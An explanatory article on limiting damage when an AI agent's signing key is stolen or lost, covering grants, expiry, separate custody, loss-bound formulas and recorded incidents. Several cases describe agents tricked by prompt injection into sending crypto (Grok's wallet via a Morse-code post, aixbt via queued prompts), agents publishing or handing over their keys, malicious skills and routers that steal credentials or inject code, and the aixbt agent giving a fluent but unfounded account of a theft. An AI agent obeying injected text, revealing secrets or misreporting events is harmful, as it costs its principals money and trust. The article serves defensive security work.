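# When an AI agent's signing key is stolen or lost: limiting the damage with bounded grants, expiry and separate custody

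## What an agent's signing key is and what its theft hands over

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods, moving money or calling services that charge for each use. The merchant, bank or service needs proof that the agent is allowed to do these things. This proof is often a digital signature, which the agent makes with a signing key, a secret number that it keeps in memory or on a device. Anyone who copies the key can make the same signatures. A thief can then do everything the agent's owner had authorized the key to do, and nothing in the signatures shows that the key was stolen.

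### What a signature proves

A signing key is the secret half of a pair. The other half, the public key, is mathematically linked to it, and the owner can give it to anybody. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, describes how the two keys work together. The signer usually starts by running the message through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same result. The signer then combines this string with the signing key to compute the signature. To check the signature, the verifier runs a different computation on the message, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching signing key produced that signature for that exact message, so it fails if someone alters even one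 digit of an amount on the way. Because the verifier needs no secret, a bank can check an agent's signatures without being able to forge them.

All of this ties a message to a key. Tying the key to a person takes further steps, so NIST's standard uses the term "claimed signatory" until the verifier has grounds to believe in the signer's identity. Those grounds might come from a certificate, a record in which a trusted party vouches that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. The verifier may then conclude that the key's owner signed the message, but this assumes that only the owner can use the signing key, which the verifier cannot check. The standard makes the owner responsible for guarding the key, and the security of the whole system depends on the owner doing so. After a theft, signatures still verify as before, even though the assumption is now false.

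*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of a Google protocol for payments by agents, concludes that a valid signature shows that someone used the key. It does not show whether the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, approved the action.

### A purchasing agent and its bank

Suppose a firm keeps $50,000 in a bank account for supplies and wants an AI agent to pay its approved suppliers from that account. The arrangement takes five steps.

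1. The firm makes a key pair for itself. The secret half is the owner key, which a finance manager keeps on a device that the agent cannot reach. The firm registers the public half with the bank.
2. The firm makes another key pair for the agent. Its secret half is the agent's signing key.
3. The manager uses the owner key to sign a grant, a record that names the agent's public key and lists what that key may do, within what limits and until when. Here the key may pay suppliers on the approved list, from this one account.
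4. When an invoice falls due, the agent writes a payment instruction, signs it with its own signing key and sends it to the bank together with the grant.
5. The bank, as verifier, checks the signature on the grant against the firm's public key, and the signature on the instruction against the agent's public key. It then compares the payment with the limits and the end date in the grant. If everything agrees, it pays.

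The manager can be absent for the last two steps. AP2, the Google protocol that Aviv and colleagues studied, has the same basic structure in its mode for absent users. The user approves a set of constraints, and the agent later signs a purchase that must fit them. The signed constraints contain the agent's public key, as AP2's worked example shows, so a merchant can trace the purchase back to the user.

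The bank does not check which machine or person sent the instruction. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry body that develops identity standards, distinguishes capability from authority. Capability is what a system is technically able to do, authority is the legitimate right to do it, and an automated system has only the authority that a principal has delegated to it. A thief with the agent's key has the capability but not the authority. The bank cannot tell the two apart, because possession of the key is the only evidence of authority it asks for.

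### Standing authority and approval of each action

The grant in this example gives the agent standing authority, which is permission given in advance for actions that nobody will approve one by one. If the firm instead required the manager to confirm every payment, a stolen agent key would be much less useful to a thief, since each payment would still need the manager's consent.

People give up that protection because they want the agent to work while they are away, and because an agent can act faster than anyone can read. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, describes an agent that manages an advertising budget. One instruction from an analyst could trigger hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. Other tasks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts and equipment,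 may take weeks and outlast any login session. For the fast agents, South recommends that the service receiving the requests enforce limits set in advance, such as a budget and a list of approved targets.

Requiring a person to approve each action also protects less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In a controlled study, the company had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more requests. These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment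 where they had little to lose. A finance manager may well look harder at a payment than a tester does at a line of code, but probably won't give the fiftieth invoice of the day as much attention as the first.

In the same data, users rejected 39% of the whole plans the coding agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This favours grants, because signing a grant is more like approving a plan than approving a single command. The manager's one decision about the grant may therefore be better than the hundreds it replaces. This is an inference from programming to payments, which Anthropic did not test.

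*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service, whether with the secret itself or with anything derived from it that the service accepts. An agent with standing authority to pay suppliers overnight needs this ability, so anyone who copies its key gets it too. South makes a similar point about agents on long tasks, whose lasting identity becomes a high-value target because a thief can go on using it across many systems. *SUDP* proposes denying the agent reusable authority and having an approver sign off each operation. The approver may be another program, but if it is a person, the firm must again wake the manager to approve overnight payments.

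### Bearer credentials and key-bound credentials

A credential is anything that a party presents to gain access. Many are bearer credentials, strings of characters that work for whoever has them. API keys (passwords for programs) and ordinary access tokens are bearer credentials, and agents depend on them heavily. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials, and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens.

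The trouble with a bearer credential is that the agent has to reveal it in order to use it. Every service that receives the string could replay it elsewhere, and so could anyone who finds it in a log file. A key-bound credential removes this weakness, because it works only together with a fresh signature from a named key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one widely used version, an extension of the OAuth standard by which websites and apps give each other limited access. It works as follows:

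- When the client asks for an access token, it signs the request and encloses its public key, and the server that issues the token ties it to that key.
- With every later request the client sends the token and a new signature. The signature covers the address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
- The receiving server refuses the request unless the signature matches the key to which the token belongs.

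The agent never sends its signing key, so someone who copies the token in transit has nothing to sign with. Copying a signature along with the token helps only a little, because the signature works for only one address and servers should accept it for no more than seconds or minutes.

The firm's grant is also key-bound. An eavesdropper who intercepts it on its way to the bank learns who the suppliers are but cannot pay anyone with it.

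Binding gives no protection, however, once a thief has the key. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifying the identity of agents, acknowledges that the protocol has no defence against an attacker who holds the agent's private key. A signing key is in this respect a bearer secret, since it works for whoever has it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes the same problem on public blockchains, shared ledgers where signatures move money directly. In the simplest arrangement there, no grant limits what the key can do with the funds, so whoever has the key controls the assets, and nobody can reverse a transfer once it is final. Binding still makes the problem smaller, because the agent has to protect a key that it never needs to show anyone rather than a string that it must show to everyone, though it also makes that key more valuable.

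### Four events that look alike

People call an agent "compromised" after any of four events, which need different responses. The table lists these events for the purchasing agent.

| Event | Who can still act | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft: someone else obtains a working copy of the agent's key | The agent and the thief | Valid signatures under a valid grant, from two senders it cannot tell apart |
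| Key loss: the agent can no longer use its key | Nobody, unless a copy exists elsewhere | No more payment instructions |
| Misuse in place: the key stays put, but an attacker tricks the agent into signing | The agent, to the attacker's benefit | Valid signatures from the usual sender, for payments the firm did not want |
| Theft of the owner key | The firm, the thief and any agent that either of them appoints | Valid new grants, perhaps for a key it has never met |

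Key theft is easy to miss because copying a key leaves the original in place. The agent goes on paying real invoices, and nobody at the firm finds anything missing. The bank is no better placed to notice. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, reports that when agents deal with one another, the receiving agent likewise cannot distinguish the legitimate party from an impersonator with a copied credential. The urgent task is to make the bank stop accepting the key, and the exposure window runs from the theft until it does.

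Losing a key, for example when a disk fails, does much less harm than having it stolen. The agent's work stops, but the money is safe and the firm can issue a replacement without rushing. It can be hard, though, to know that a key is only lost. If a laptop goes missing, a thief may have it, and a firm that can't rule that out should treat the key as stolen.

Replacing the key would not help against misuse in place. In this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice or on a supplier's web page, and the agent reads it and obeys. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, lists this under the old name "confused deputy" and separates it from credential theft because the agent is authorised and only the use is unintended. An agent with a new key would read the same invoice and make the same payment. The firm has to stop the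 agent itself, or at least keep the malicious text away from it.

Hardware that prevents a key from being exported does not help much against an attacker who can run code inside the client. Fett and colleagues explain that such an attacker can still have the key sign anything while the client is online. The attacker can also collect signatures dated in the future and use them after the break-in ends, without ever having the key itself. The server can prevent this by requiring each signature to include a recent value that the attacker could not have predicted.

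The owner key gives a thief more power than the agent's key does. Aviv and colleagues treat control of the user's key and control of the agent's key as separate powers of an attacker. An attacker with the agent's key can sign purchases, but he needs the user's key to sign the constraints that those purchases must meet. A thief who has the firm's owner key can therefore act without using the agent. He can sign a grant for a key of his own, leave out the list of suppliers and set the limit at the full balance. Cancelling the agent's key would not stop him, and the firm must reach the bank by some route that does not rely on the owner key, since the thief can now sign as the firm. This is why the manager keeps the owner key on a separate device. Ganesan's design also separates the keys, keeping the human approver's key on that person's own authenticator and the agent's keys elsewhere.

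### Planning for a theft

Firms can prevent some thefts by guarding their keys carefully, but secrets still leak. Ganesan cites a survey of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public view in 2025. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 add-ons for AI agents in which 520, about 3%, leaked credentials in a way that an attacker could exploit. These counts cover many kinds of secrets, so they don't measure how often agents' signing keys are stolen. Still, they suggest it would be imprudent to rely on a key staying secret for as long as the agent is in service.

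It is therefore sensible to assume that someone will one day take the agent's key. The size of the key's standing authority then determines the damage. A thief can take $50,000 if the grant lets the key spend the whole account, but a smaller grant limits the loss, however clever the break-in was. The firm can calculate this loss bound, the most a thief could take with a given key, before any theft happens.

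Three measures can reduce the damage from a stolen signing key. A bounded grant restricts what the key can do, such as whom it can pay and how much. Expiry ends the permission at a set time, even if nobody has noticed a theft. Separate custody keeps the key with another party or device that signs at the agent's request, so someone who breaks into the agent finds no key to copy.

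## How agents' keys have been taken: recorded cases

Most of the recorded thefts from AI agents involve cryptocurrency, which agents keep in wallets on public blockchains. A wallet is essentially a key pair with an address derived from the public key, and in the simplest wallets no grant limits what the key can spend. Other agents have lost control of the credentials they use to post messages or read customer records.

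### Owockibot's published keys

In February 2026 Owockibot, an AI agent with its own crypto wallet, published the wallet's keys, so a thief could use them without breaking in. The loss was about $2,100 because little money had gone into the wallet.

Agents can make this mistake because a language model can repeat text it has read in text it writes. A signing key stored where the model can read it may end up in a public post or an email to a supplier. Agents other than Owockibot may have leaked keys too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) is a study of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. It reports 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments from 101 agents. The scan only matched patterns, so some of these strings may have been invented or long out of use.

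### aixbt and the operators' dashboard

aixbt is an account on X that comments on crypto markets, and its makers present it as an autonomous AI agent. At 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder got into the dashboard from which its operators run it and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then sent the intruder 55.5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The database values the loss at about $106,200, and The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) at about $100,000.

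The early explanations conflicted. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the agent's account announced it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". The account elsewhere gave the sum as 30 ether. The agent's developer, who posts as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked it and blamed unauthorised access to part of the infrastructure. The agent then dropped its claim that it had been baited. Its first explanation deserves little weight, since a language model can produce a fluent explanation of an event it has no record of. The developer could presumably look at the servers, but also had a product to protect, and the project's own crypto token fell by more than 21% that day. When The Block reported the theft, nobody had published a technical breakdown.

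On either account, two messages were enough to move 55 ether, so neither a cap on single transfers nor a human check prevented the theft. The loss was limited because the ether was in a separate "simulation wallet", which the agent used to build model portfolios. The operators said that their core systems were unaffected. They paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys. Replacing the keys was sensible because an intruder on the servers might have copied the old ones, but it would not have been enough on its own. Anyone who could still log in to the dashboard could have had the agent sign with the new ones.

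### Grok's wallet and the 14 Bankr wallets

Bankr is a crypto service that people use by writing to an AI assistant, Bankrbot. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

On 4 May 2026 an attacker got Grok and Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, out of Grok's wallet by posting a message in Morse code on X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so its figures need some caution. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* found that the attacker had not compromised any private key. Before posting, the attacker had identified a Bankr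 membership token in the wallet, which widened what the wallet could transfer within Bankr. CryptoSlate treats the token as one part of the explanation. This is a strange way to set a spending limit, because the limit depended partly on what the wallet held. The purchasing agent's bank instead looks for limits in a grant that the manager signed.

Later that month someone took funds from 14 Bankr wallets, and accounts conflict on both the cause and the amount. AMBCrypto (2026) put Bankr's total losses at $150,000, which equals the OECD's lower estimate for Grok's wallet alone. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some losses twice. AMBCrypto quotes Yu Xian of the blockchain security company SlowMist, who thought the attack looked like "a combo of social engineering exploits targeting Grok + Bankrbot" and compared it to the earlier theft.

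Xian's view was tentative, and an attacker with stolen keys could also have emptied 14 wallets. If the attacker tricked the assistant, new keys would not help, and Bankr has to change which messages the assistant obeys. If the attacker had copies of the keys, every other wallet whose key was stored in the same place is in danger until its owner moves the money out.

### Moltbook's open database

In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post in its name. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, the code that every visitor's browser downloaded from the site contained a key that opened the live database without a login. The database held the registered agents' API keys and private messages, along with their owners' email addresses.

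An agent's Moltbook key only allowed posting as that agent, which limited what a thief could do with it. Okta, which sells identity software and so has some interest in emphasizing such risks, suggests that someone could have used a popular agent to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency. Neither report describes a financial loss, and Moltbook fixed the vulnerability after outsiders pointed it out. The agents' owners had done nothing wrong, but the service they registered with kept everyone's keys in one place.

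### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

The case with the most victims had the same cause. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales-software company. Companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, by giving Drift OAuth tokens. These include refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Salesloft therefore held working credentials for many other companies.

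Google's threat intelligence group found that an attacker used Drift's tokens against Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The report does not explain how the attacker obtained the tokens. The attacker counted each customer's accounts, users and sales opportunities, exported large volumes of data, and searched that data for more secrets, such as passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker's main aim was to get these secrets.

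The search for secrets makes the damage hard to bound, because even a token that can read customer records but not make payments can lead a thief into other systems. If an employee once pasted a cloud password into a support case, a thief with the token can read the password and then enter a system that Drift never had access to.

On 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Revoking the refresh tokens was essential because the attacker could have used them to get new access tokens as old ones expired. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for another product, Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only accounts that their owners had connected to Drift, not the other accounts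 at the same companies.

Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived, so each customer could check what had left its system. Larsen and colleagues do not estimate the financial cost.

### Which event each case was

The table sorts the cases by the four events that look alike from outside.

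| Case | Route in | Loss | What limited it | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen OAuth tokens | Data of possibly 700+ organisations | Revocation; only connected accounts exposed | Key theft (of tokens) |
| aixbt, March 2025 | Operators' dashboard | 55.5 ether, about $100,000 | Separate wallet | Misuse in place |
| Owockibot, February 2026 | Agent published its keys | About $2,100 | Small balance | Key theft |
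| Moltbook, early 2026 | Open database | None reported | Keys could only post | Exposed keys; no theft reported |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | Morse-code message | $150,000–$200,000 | Not established | Misuse in place |
| 14 Bankr wallets, May 2026 | Accounts conflict | $150,000 by one account | Not established | Probably misuse in place |

The aixbt case counts as misuse in place because the intruder did not need the agent's key, but it fits its label least well of the cases here. The prompts queued from the dashboard carried the operators' own authority, so the intruder did not have to fool the agent into treating a stranger's text as an instruction, as someone injecting a prompt through an invoice must. In this respect the case is close to theft of the owner key, and the firm in the example should protect the screen from which its staff direct the purchasing agent about as carefully as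 the manager's signing device.

None of these cases involves a key lost without theft. Such losses probably attract less attention because there is no thief. Faulty software can cause them. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a security audit, describes a bug in uAgents, Fetch.AI's toolkit for building agents. When an agent first starts, the toolkit mistakenly generates two different wallet keys, uses one and saves the other. After a restart, the agent loads the saved key and gets a new address. Nobody can then move money sent to the old address, because its key no longer exists. The auditors confirmed the bug by running the code, but they report no owner who lost money through it.

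### How secrets get out

The same audit found that uAgents writes both its identity signing key and its wallet key, unencrypted, to a file in the folder where the program runs. Any other program that can read the file can copy both keys. The best measurement of how common such carelessness is comes from a paper that Yu and colleagues cite, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It audited 17,022 skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, such as reading web pages or handling a calendar.

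In February 2026, the researchers took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on one large marketplace. They searched the text and code for suspicious handling of credentials, which left 3,156 skills. They ran each of these on an isolated test machine that held fake credentials and checked whether the skill leaked them. Of these skills, 1,427 showed something suspicious. Some skills have to send a password to log in to a service, so three reviewers compared what each of the 1,427 did with what it was supposed to do. They concluded that 520 skills leaked credentials, 437 through negligence and 83 because the skill was malicious.

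The most common fault, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 negligent ones, was leftover test code that printed values such as access tokens. Programmers had forgotten to remove it before publishing. This does limited harm in ordinary software, but agent software passes whatever a skill prints to the language model, so anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get the token by asking for it. Another 107 skills had real credentials written into their code or documentation. In about 72% of these cases, the development history showed signs of an AI coding assistant. This fits the idea that such tools repeat bad habits, but does not prove it, because there was no comparison group.

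The malicious skills included a useful function to hide the theft. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credentials file and sent the contents to the attacker.

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal use. That seems high, because they also describe 237 skills as behaving normally until a hostile instruction in outside content triggered the leak. Their sample came from a single marketplace, and the tests show that a skill could leak a credential, not that anyone stole one. The risk still matters to a firm choosing skills for its purchasing agent. A skill usually runs with all the access of the program that loads it, so an unrelated skill for formatting spreadsheets could read a signing key stored on the same machine.

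In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used program for passing agents' requests to different AI models, appeared in the main public library of Python software. They stole credentials and wallets, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) traces the attack to a stolen publishing token, which let the attacker release software under LiteLLM's name.

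A thief may be able to work out a key without access to it. Fortune (2026) describes an attack on owners of Coldcard devices, which store bitcoin keys. A wallet computes its keys from a recovery phrase, and some of these devices had generated their phrases in a predictable way. Attackers reproduced the process on their own computers, guessed phrases and opened wallets. An agent's key would be open to the same attack if the software that created it used predictable numbers, however carefully the firm stored it afterwards.

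### What happens to a secret after it leaks

A leaked secret does harm only if somebody finds it and tries it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens, using their own credentials, in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They studied routers, which are services that forward traffic between an agent and the companies that run AI models. People use routers to reach several models through one account or to get cheaper access. A router can read every request and reply in full because the agent's encrypted connection ends there and the router opens a new one to the model's provider.

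The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones, then ran an agent through each on an isolated machine. The data the agent sent included planted credentials for Amazon's cloud, so the researchers could detect any later use of them.

- Nine routers, one paid and eight free, altered the model's replies so that the agent would run malicious code.
- Seventeen free routers led to later use of a planted cloud credential.
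- One free router led to the emptying of an Ethereum wallet whose key the researchers had let it see. Blake Crosley, working from the paper's full text, puts the loss at under $50.

About 4% of the free routers led to the use of a stolen cloud credential during the test. The share that steal credentials may be higher, because a router can copy a secret for use after the test. Two of the nine that injected code tried to avoid detection, and one of those behaved normally for the first 50 requests. However, the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers were built from two open-source templates. A firm that connects directly to a model's provider, or through a large cloud company, has no reason to expect a similar rate.

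If the purchasing agent's signing key ever appears in text the agent sends to the model, a dishonest router can copy the key. A router that injects code is more dangerous, because the code runs on the agent's own machine and can look for the key there, even if the agent has never sent it to the model.

Liu and colleagues then deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI API keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use) through it. The researchers also set up poorly protected routers as decoys, which soon began to receive strangers' traffic. That traffic contained 99 credentials, in 440 sessions of a coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking anyone. These users had probably never heard of the decoys, because they had chosen a different router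 and another operator behind it had added the decoys to the chain.

Deleting a leaked credential does not undo the leak. After Chen and colleagues warned the developers, credentials that had disappeared from the original skills were still present in more than 50 copies made by other people, which the developers can't change. A leaked credential stays usable until the service that accepts it starts refusing it. Many developers may believe they have solved the problem when they have only removed the credential from their own skill.

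### Why nobody knows the rate

Fortune counts 207 separate attacks on crypto holders and services over six months of 2026, but no comparable count exists for AI agents. The cases above reached the public because the sums were large, the agent's blunder made a good story, or a company had to warn its customers. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025), an analysis of the theft of about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025, came out two days after the attack. By contrast, someone who loses $300 from an agent's wallet has little reason to tell anyone, and may blame a bad trade for the missing money.

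Crypto cases are probably over-represented among recorded cases too. Anyone can see a wallet being emptied on a public blockchain, but only the company and its bank can see a fraudulent payment from the company's account, and neither gains much by announcing it.

Even a complete list of thefts would not give a theft rate, because nobody knows how many agents hold keys. A handful of thefts would be far more worrying among ten thousand such agents than among ten million. The percentages from the skills audit and the router study do not give a rate either, since they describe shares of add-ons and of routers, and one popular skill may run in thousands of agents while another runs in none.

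The firm therefore has no sound way to put a number on the chance that someone will steal its purchasing agent's key this year.

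## Working out the most a stolen key could cost

The firm can calculate the most it could lose to a stolen key without knowing how likely a theft is. It needs the limits in the grant, the account balance, and guesses about how fast a thief would work and how long the firm would take to stop the theft. It should do this before switching the agent on, when changing the grant takes only another signature from the manager.

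### The formula

The loss bound is the smallest of four amounts:

loss bound = min(B, C, n × a, a × r × W)

- B is the balance that the key can reach.
- C is what remains of the cumulative cap, the limit on the sum of all payments under the grant.
- n is the number of payments the grant still allows, and a is the per-action cap, the limit on any single payment.
- r is the number of payments a thief can make in a minute, and W is the exposure window in minutes.

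The window W is either the time to expiry or the time to notice the theft plus the time to cut off the key, whichever is shorter.

A thief has to stay within all four amounts, so he can take no more than the lowest. If the grant lacks one of the limits, the firm leaves out any amount that depends on it. A limit counts only if the bank enforces it. A rule in the agent's own program against payments over $200 doesn't restrain someone with a copy of the key, because he will use a different program. The firm should also assume the thief can collect the money, even though the grant allows payments only to approved suppliers, because a supplier may be dishonest or may have lost control of its bank account.

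### The purchasing agent

Suppose a thief can make one payment a minute, the firm takes six hours to notice, and the bank needs another hour to stop accepting the key. The thief then has seven hours, or 420 minutes, to use the key, unless the grant expires sooner.

| Limits in the grant | What stops the thief | Loss bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | The account is empty after one payment | $50,000 |
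| $200 per payment | The account is empty after 250 payments | $50,000 |
| $200 per payment, expiry after one hour | Expiry, after 60 payments | $12,000 |
| $200 per payment, $1,000 in total | The cumulative cap, after five payments | $1,000 |
| $400 a day, theft unnoticed for 30 days | The firm notices after 30 daily allowances | $12,000 |

The $200 cap does little by itself to limit the loss. At that size, 420 payments would total $84,000, more than the account holds, so the thief would empty it in four hours and ten minutes. The cap would save money only if the firm noticed the theft and cut off the key before then.

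Adding a one-hour expiry reduces the bound to $12,000, the loss if the thief takes the key just after the manager signs the grant. This assumes he can't renew it. If he also copied whatever the agent uses to renew the grant, the window is seven hours again and the bound returns to $50,000.

The $12,000 also depends on a guess of one payment a minute, and a program can work much faster. At one payment a second, a thief would empty the account in just over four minutes, well within the hour. Unless the bank itself limits the rate, the firm should leave the fourth amount out of the formula.

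The $1,000 cumulative cap is the most dependable limit in the table because it doesn't rely on a guess about how fast the thief spends or how soon the firm notices. But it does require an accurate running total. Stripe, a payments company whose customers can issue cards, warns that its totals may lag behind actual spending by up to 30 seconds. The delay wouldn't matter if a thief made one payment a minute, but at one a second, the thief could make about 30 extra payments of $200, or $6,000 beyond the cap, before the total caught up.

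The running total can also be wrong after a failed connection. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe two workers with an allowance of one payment each. One sends its payment but never gets a reply, so the controlling program assumes the payment failed and returns the allowance to the pool. The other worker spends that allowance as well as its own. The original payment then goes through, making three payments from a total allowance of two. Zhu and Wang avoid this by counting the unconfirmed payment as spent until somebody establishes what happened.

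A limit on the number of payments is sometimes tighter than a limit on their total. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that holds valid permission for both the old and the revised versions of some payments, and so might pay the wrong ones. With amounts adapted from simulated bank data, limiting how many revised payments could go through reduced the worst-case risk by 16 to 17% compared with the tightest single cap on the amount. On 760 other cases the gain was under 3%, so a firm with a good cumulative cap should expect little more from also limiting the number of payments.

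### Allowances that refill

A daily cap limits how fast a thief can take money but not the total, so the thief can collect the full allowance every day until someone notices. The $400 cap may even delay detection, since two ordinary-looking payments a day attract less attention than an empty account. Over 30 days, a thief could take $12,000. If the 30 days begin at noon, they touch 31 calendar days, and the maximum is $12,400.

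A thief can also take two days' allowance almost at once by spending $400 just before midnight and $400 just after. In *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody*, Cui, Zhu and Tang (2026) measured this effect on a private Bitcoin test network. Their wallet's limit had room for two payments of 49,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). When the limit reset at fixed times, three payments went through around the reset, a total of 147,000 satoshis. A rolling limit, which always counts spending over the most recent period, blocked the third payment and held the total to 98,000. The payments in this test were honest, so the extra protection meant blocking a legitimate payment.

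Card limits at Stripe reset at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter, when the finance staff have probably gone home. On some blockchains, users can sign a grant whose allowance renews automatically. The documentation for Base, the crypto exchange Coinbase's blockchain, describes a field that sets how often the allowance renews. Coinbase's example values renew it every day and set an end date almost nine million years away. A developer who copied them would have a daily cap but no cumulative cap and, in practice, no expiry.

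### How long a theft goes unnoticed

Six hours to notice the theft and one hour to cut off the key are optimistic figures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025. The median was 11 days the year before. In 48% of the 2025 cases, the victim learned of the break-in from somebody else. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers.

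Cutting off a key can also take days. A contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, left some of the agency's cloud keys in a public code repository for almost six months. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the agency took more than 48 hours to invalidate them after it was warned. Ayrey, who tested the leaked credentials, found that several still worked days after the report.

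If a theft takes 14 days to notice and the key takes two more to cut off, the $400 daily cap limits the loss to $6,800, because 16 days can span parts of 17 calendar days. If the theft takes 122 days to notice, the limit is the full $50,000. Mandiant's clients had suffered intrusions into whole networks, and a firm that checks its bank statement against its invoices every week would probably notice a strange payment sooner. But a median is a poor basis for a worst case, because half of the thefts take longer to notice.

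Thefts are easier to miss when the agent's normal use is large and irregular. In March 2026 an attacker found an agent that a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had accidentally exposed to the internet (METR, 2026). The attacker asked the agent for its API key, then used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 of credits. METR runs large experiments and often sees odd error messages, so the extra traffic did not stand out.

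Billing data may appear too late to limit the loss. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of a Google account charged $14,000 wrote that the billing data took 10 hours to appear. Anyone relying on that data could not have noticed the charges within six hours. With a cumulative cap of $1,000, these delays don't change the maximum loss.

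### What breaks the calculation

The formula can give too low an answer when the firm mistakes one of its inputs. The balance is the easiest to get wrong.

If the firm tops the account up to $50,000 every night, a thief whose seven hours include the top-up can take $100,000. An automatic transfer triggered by a low balance is worse, because the thief's withdrawals bring in more money until the account behind it is empty. Cui and colleagues therefore bound the loss by the opening balance plus everything that arrives during the attack, including transfers the owner approved. Halborn, a blockchain security company, warns that thieves may hold a stolen key and wait for the owner to add money. If the firm adds $20,000 every Friday, a thief who steals the key when the balance is $200 could wait and take $20,200.

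**Credit.** An overdraft of $20,000 raises B from $50,000 to $70,000. A service that bills afterwards may have no balance to run out. A Mexican company of three developers normally paid $180 a month for Google's Gemini models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, a thief ran up that sum on the company's key in 48 hours, and Google's first reply suggested that the company would have to pay. That is about $1,700 an hour, compared with about $1,200 in the METR theft. These two cases give a starting figure for a key to an AI service that bills by use, though they don't establish a typical rate.

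METR's key had no spending ceiling because the AI company supplied the credits free and offered no way to set a ceiling at the time. If a provider sets a credit limit, that limit replaces the balance in the formula. Stripe calls the limit on its credit cards an "exposure limit", and it covers the combined spending of all accounts in a customer's card program.

A budget alert cannot replace a spending cap, because it only helps someone notice the charges sooner, and only if they read it. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer whose key was visible in a public website's code described how the charges continued after the alert went off, until Google suspended the project.

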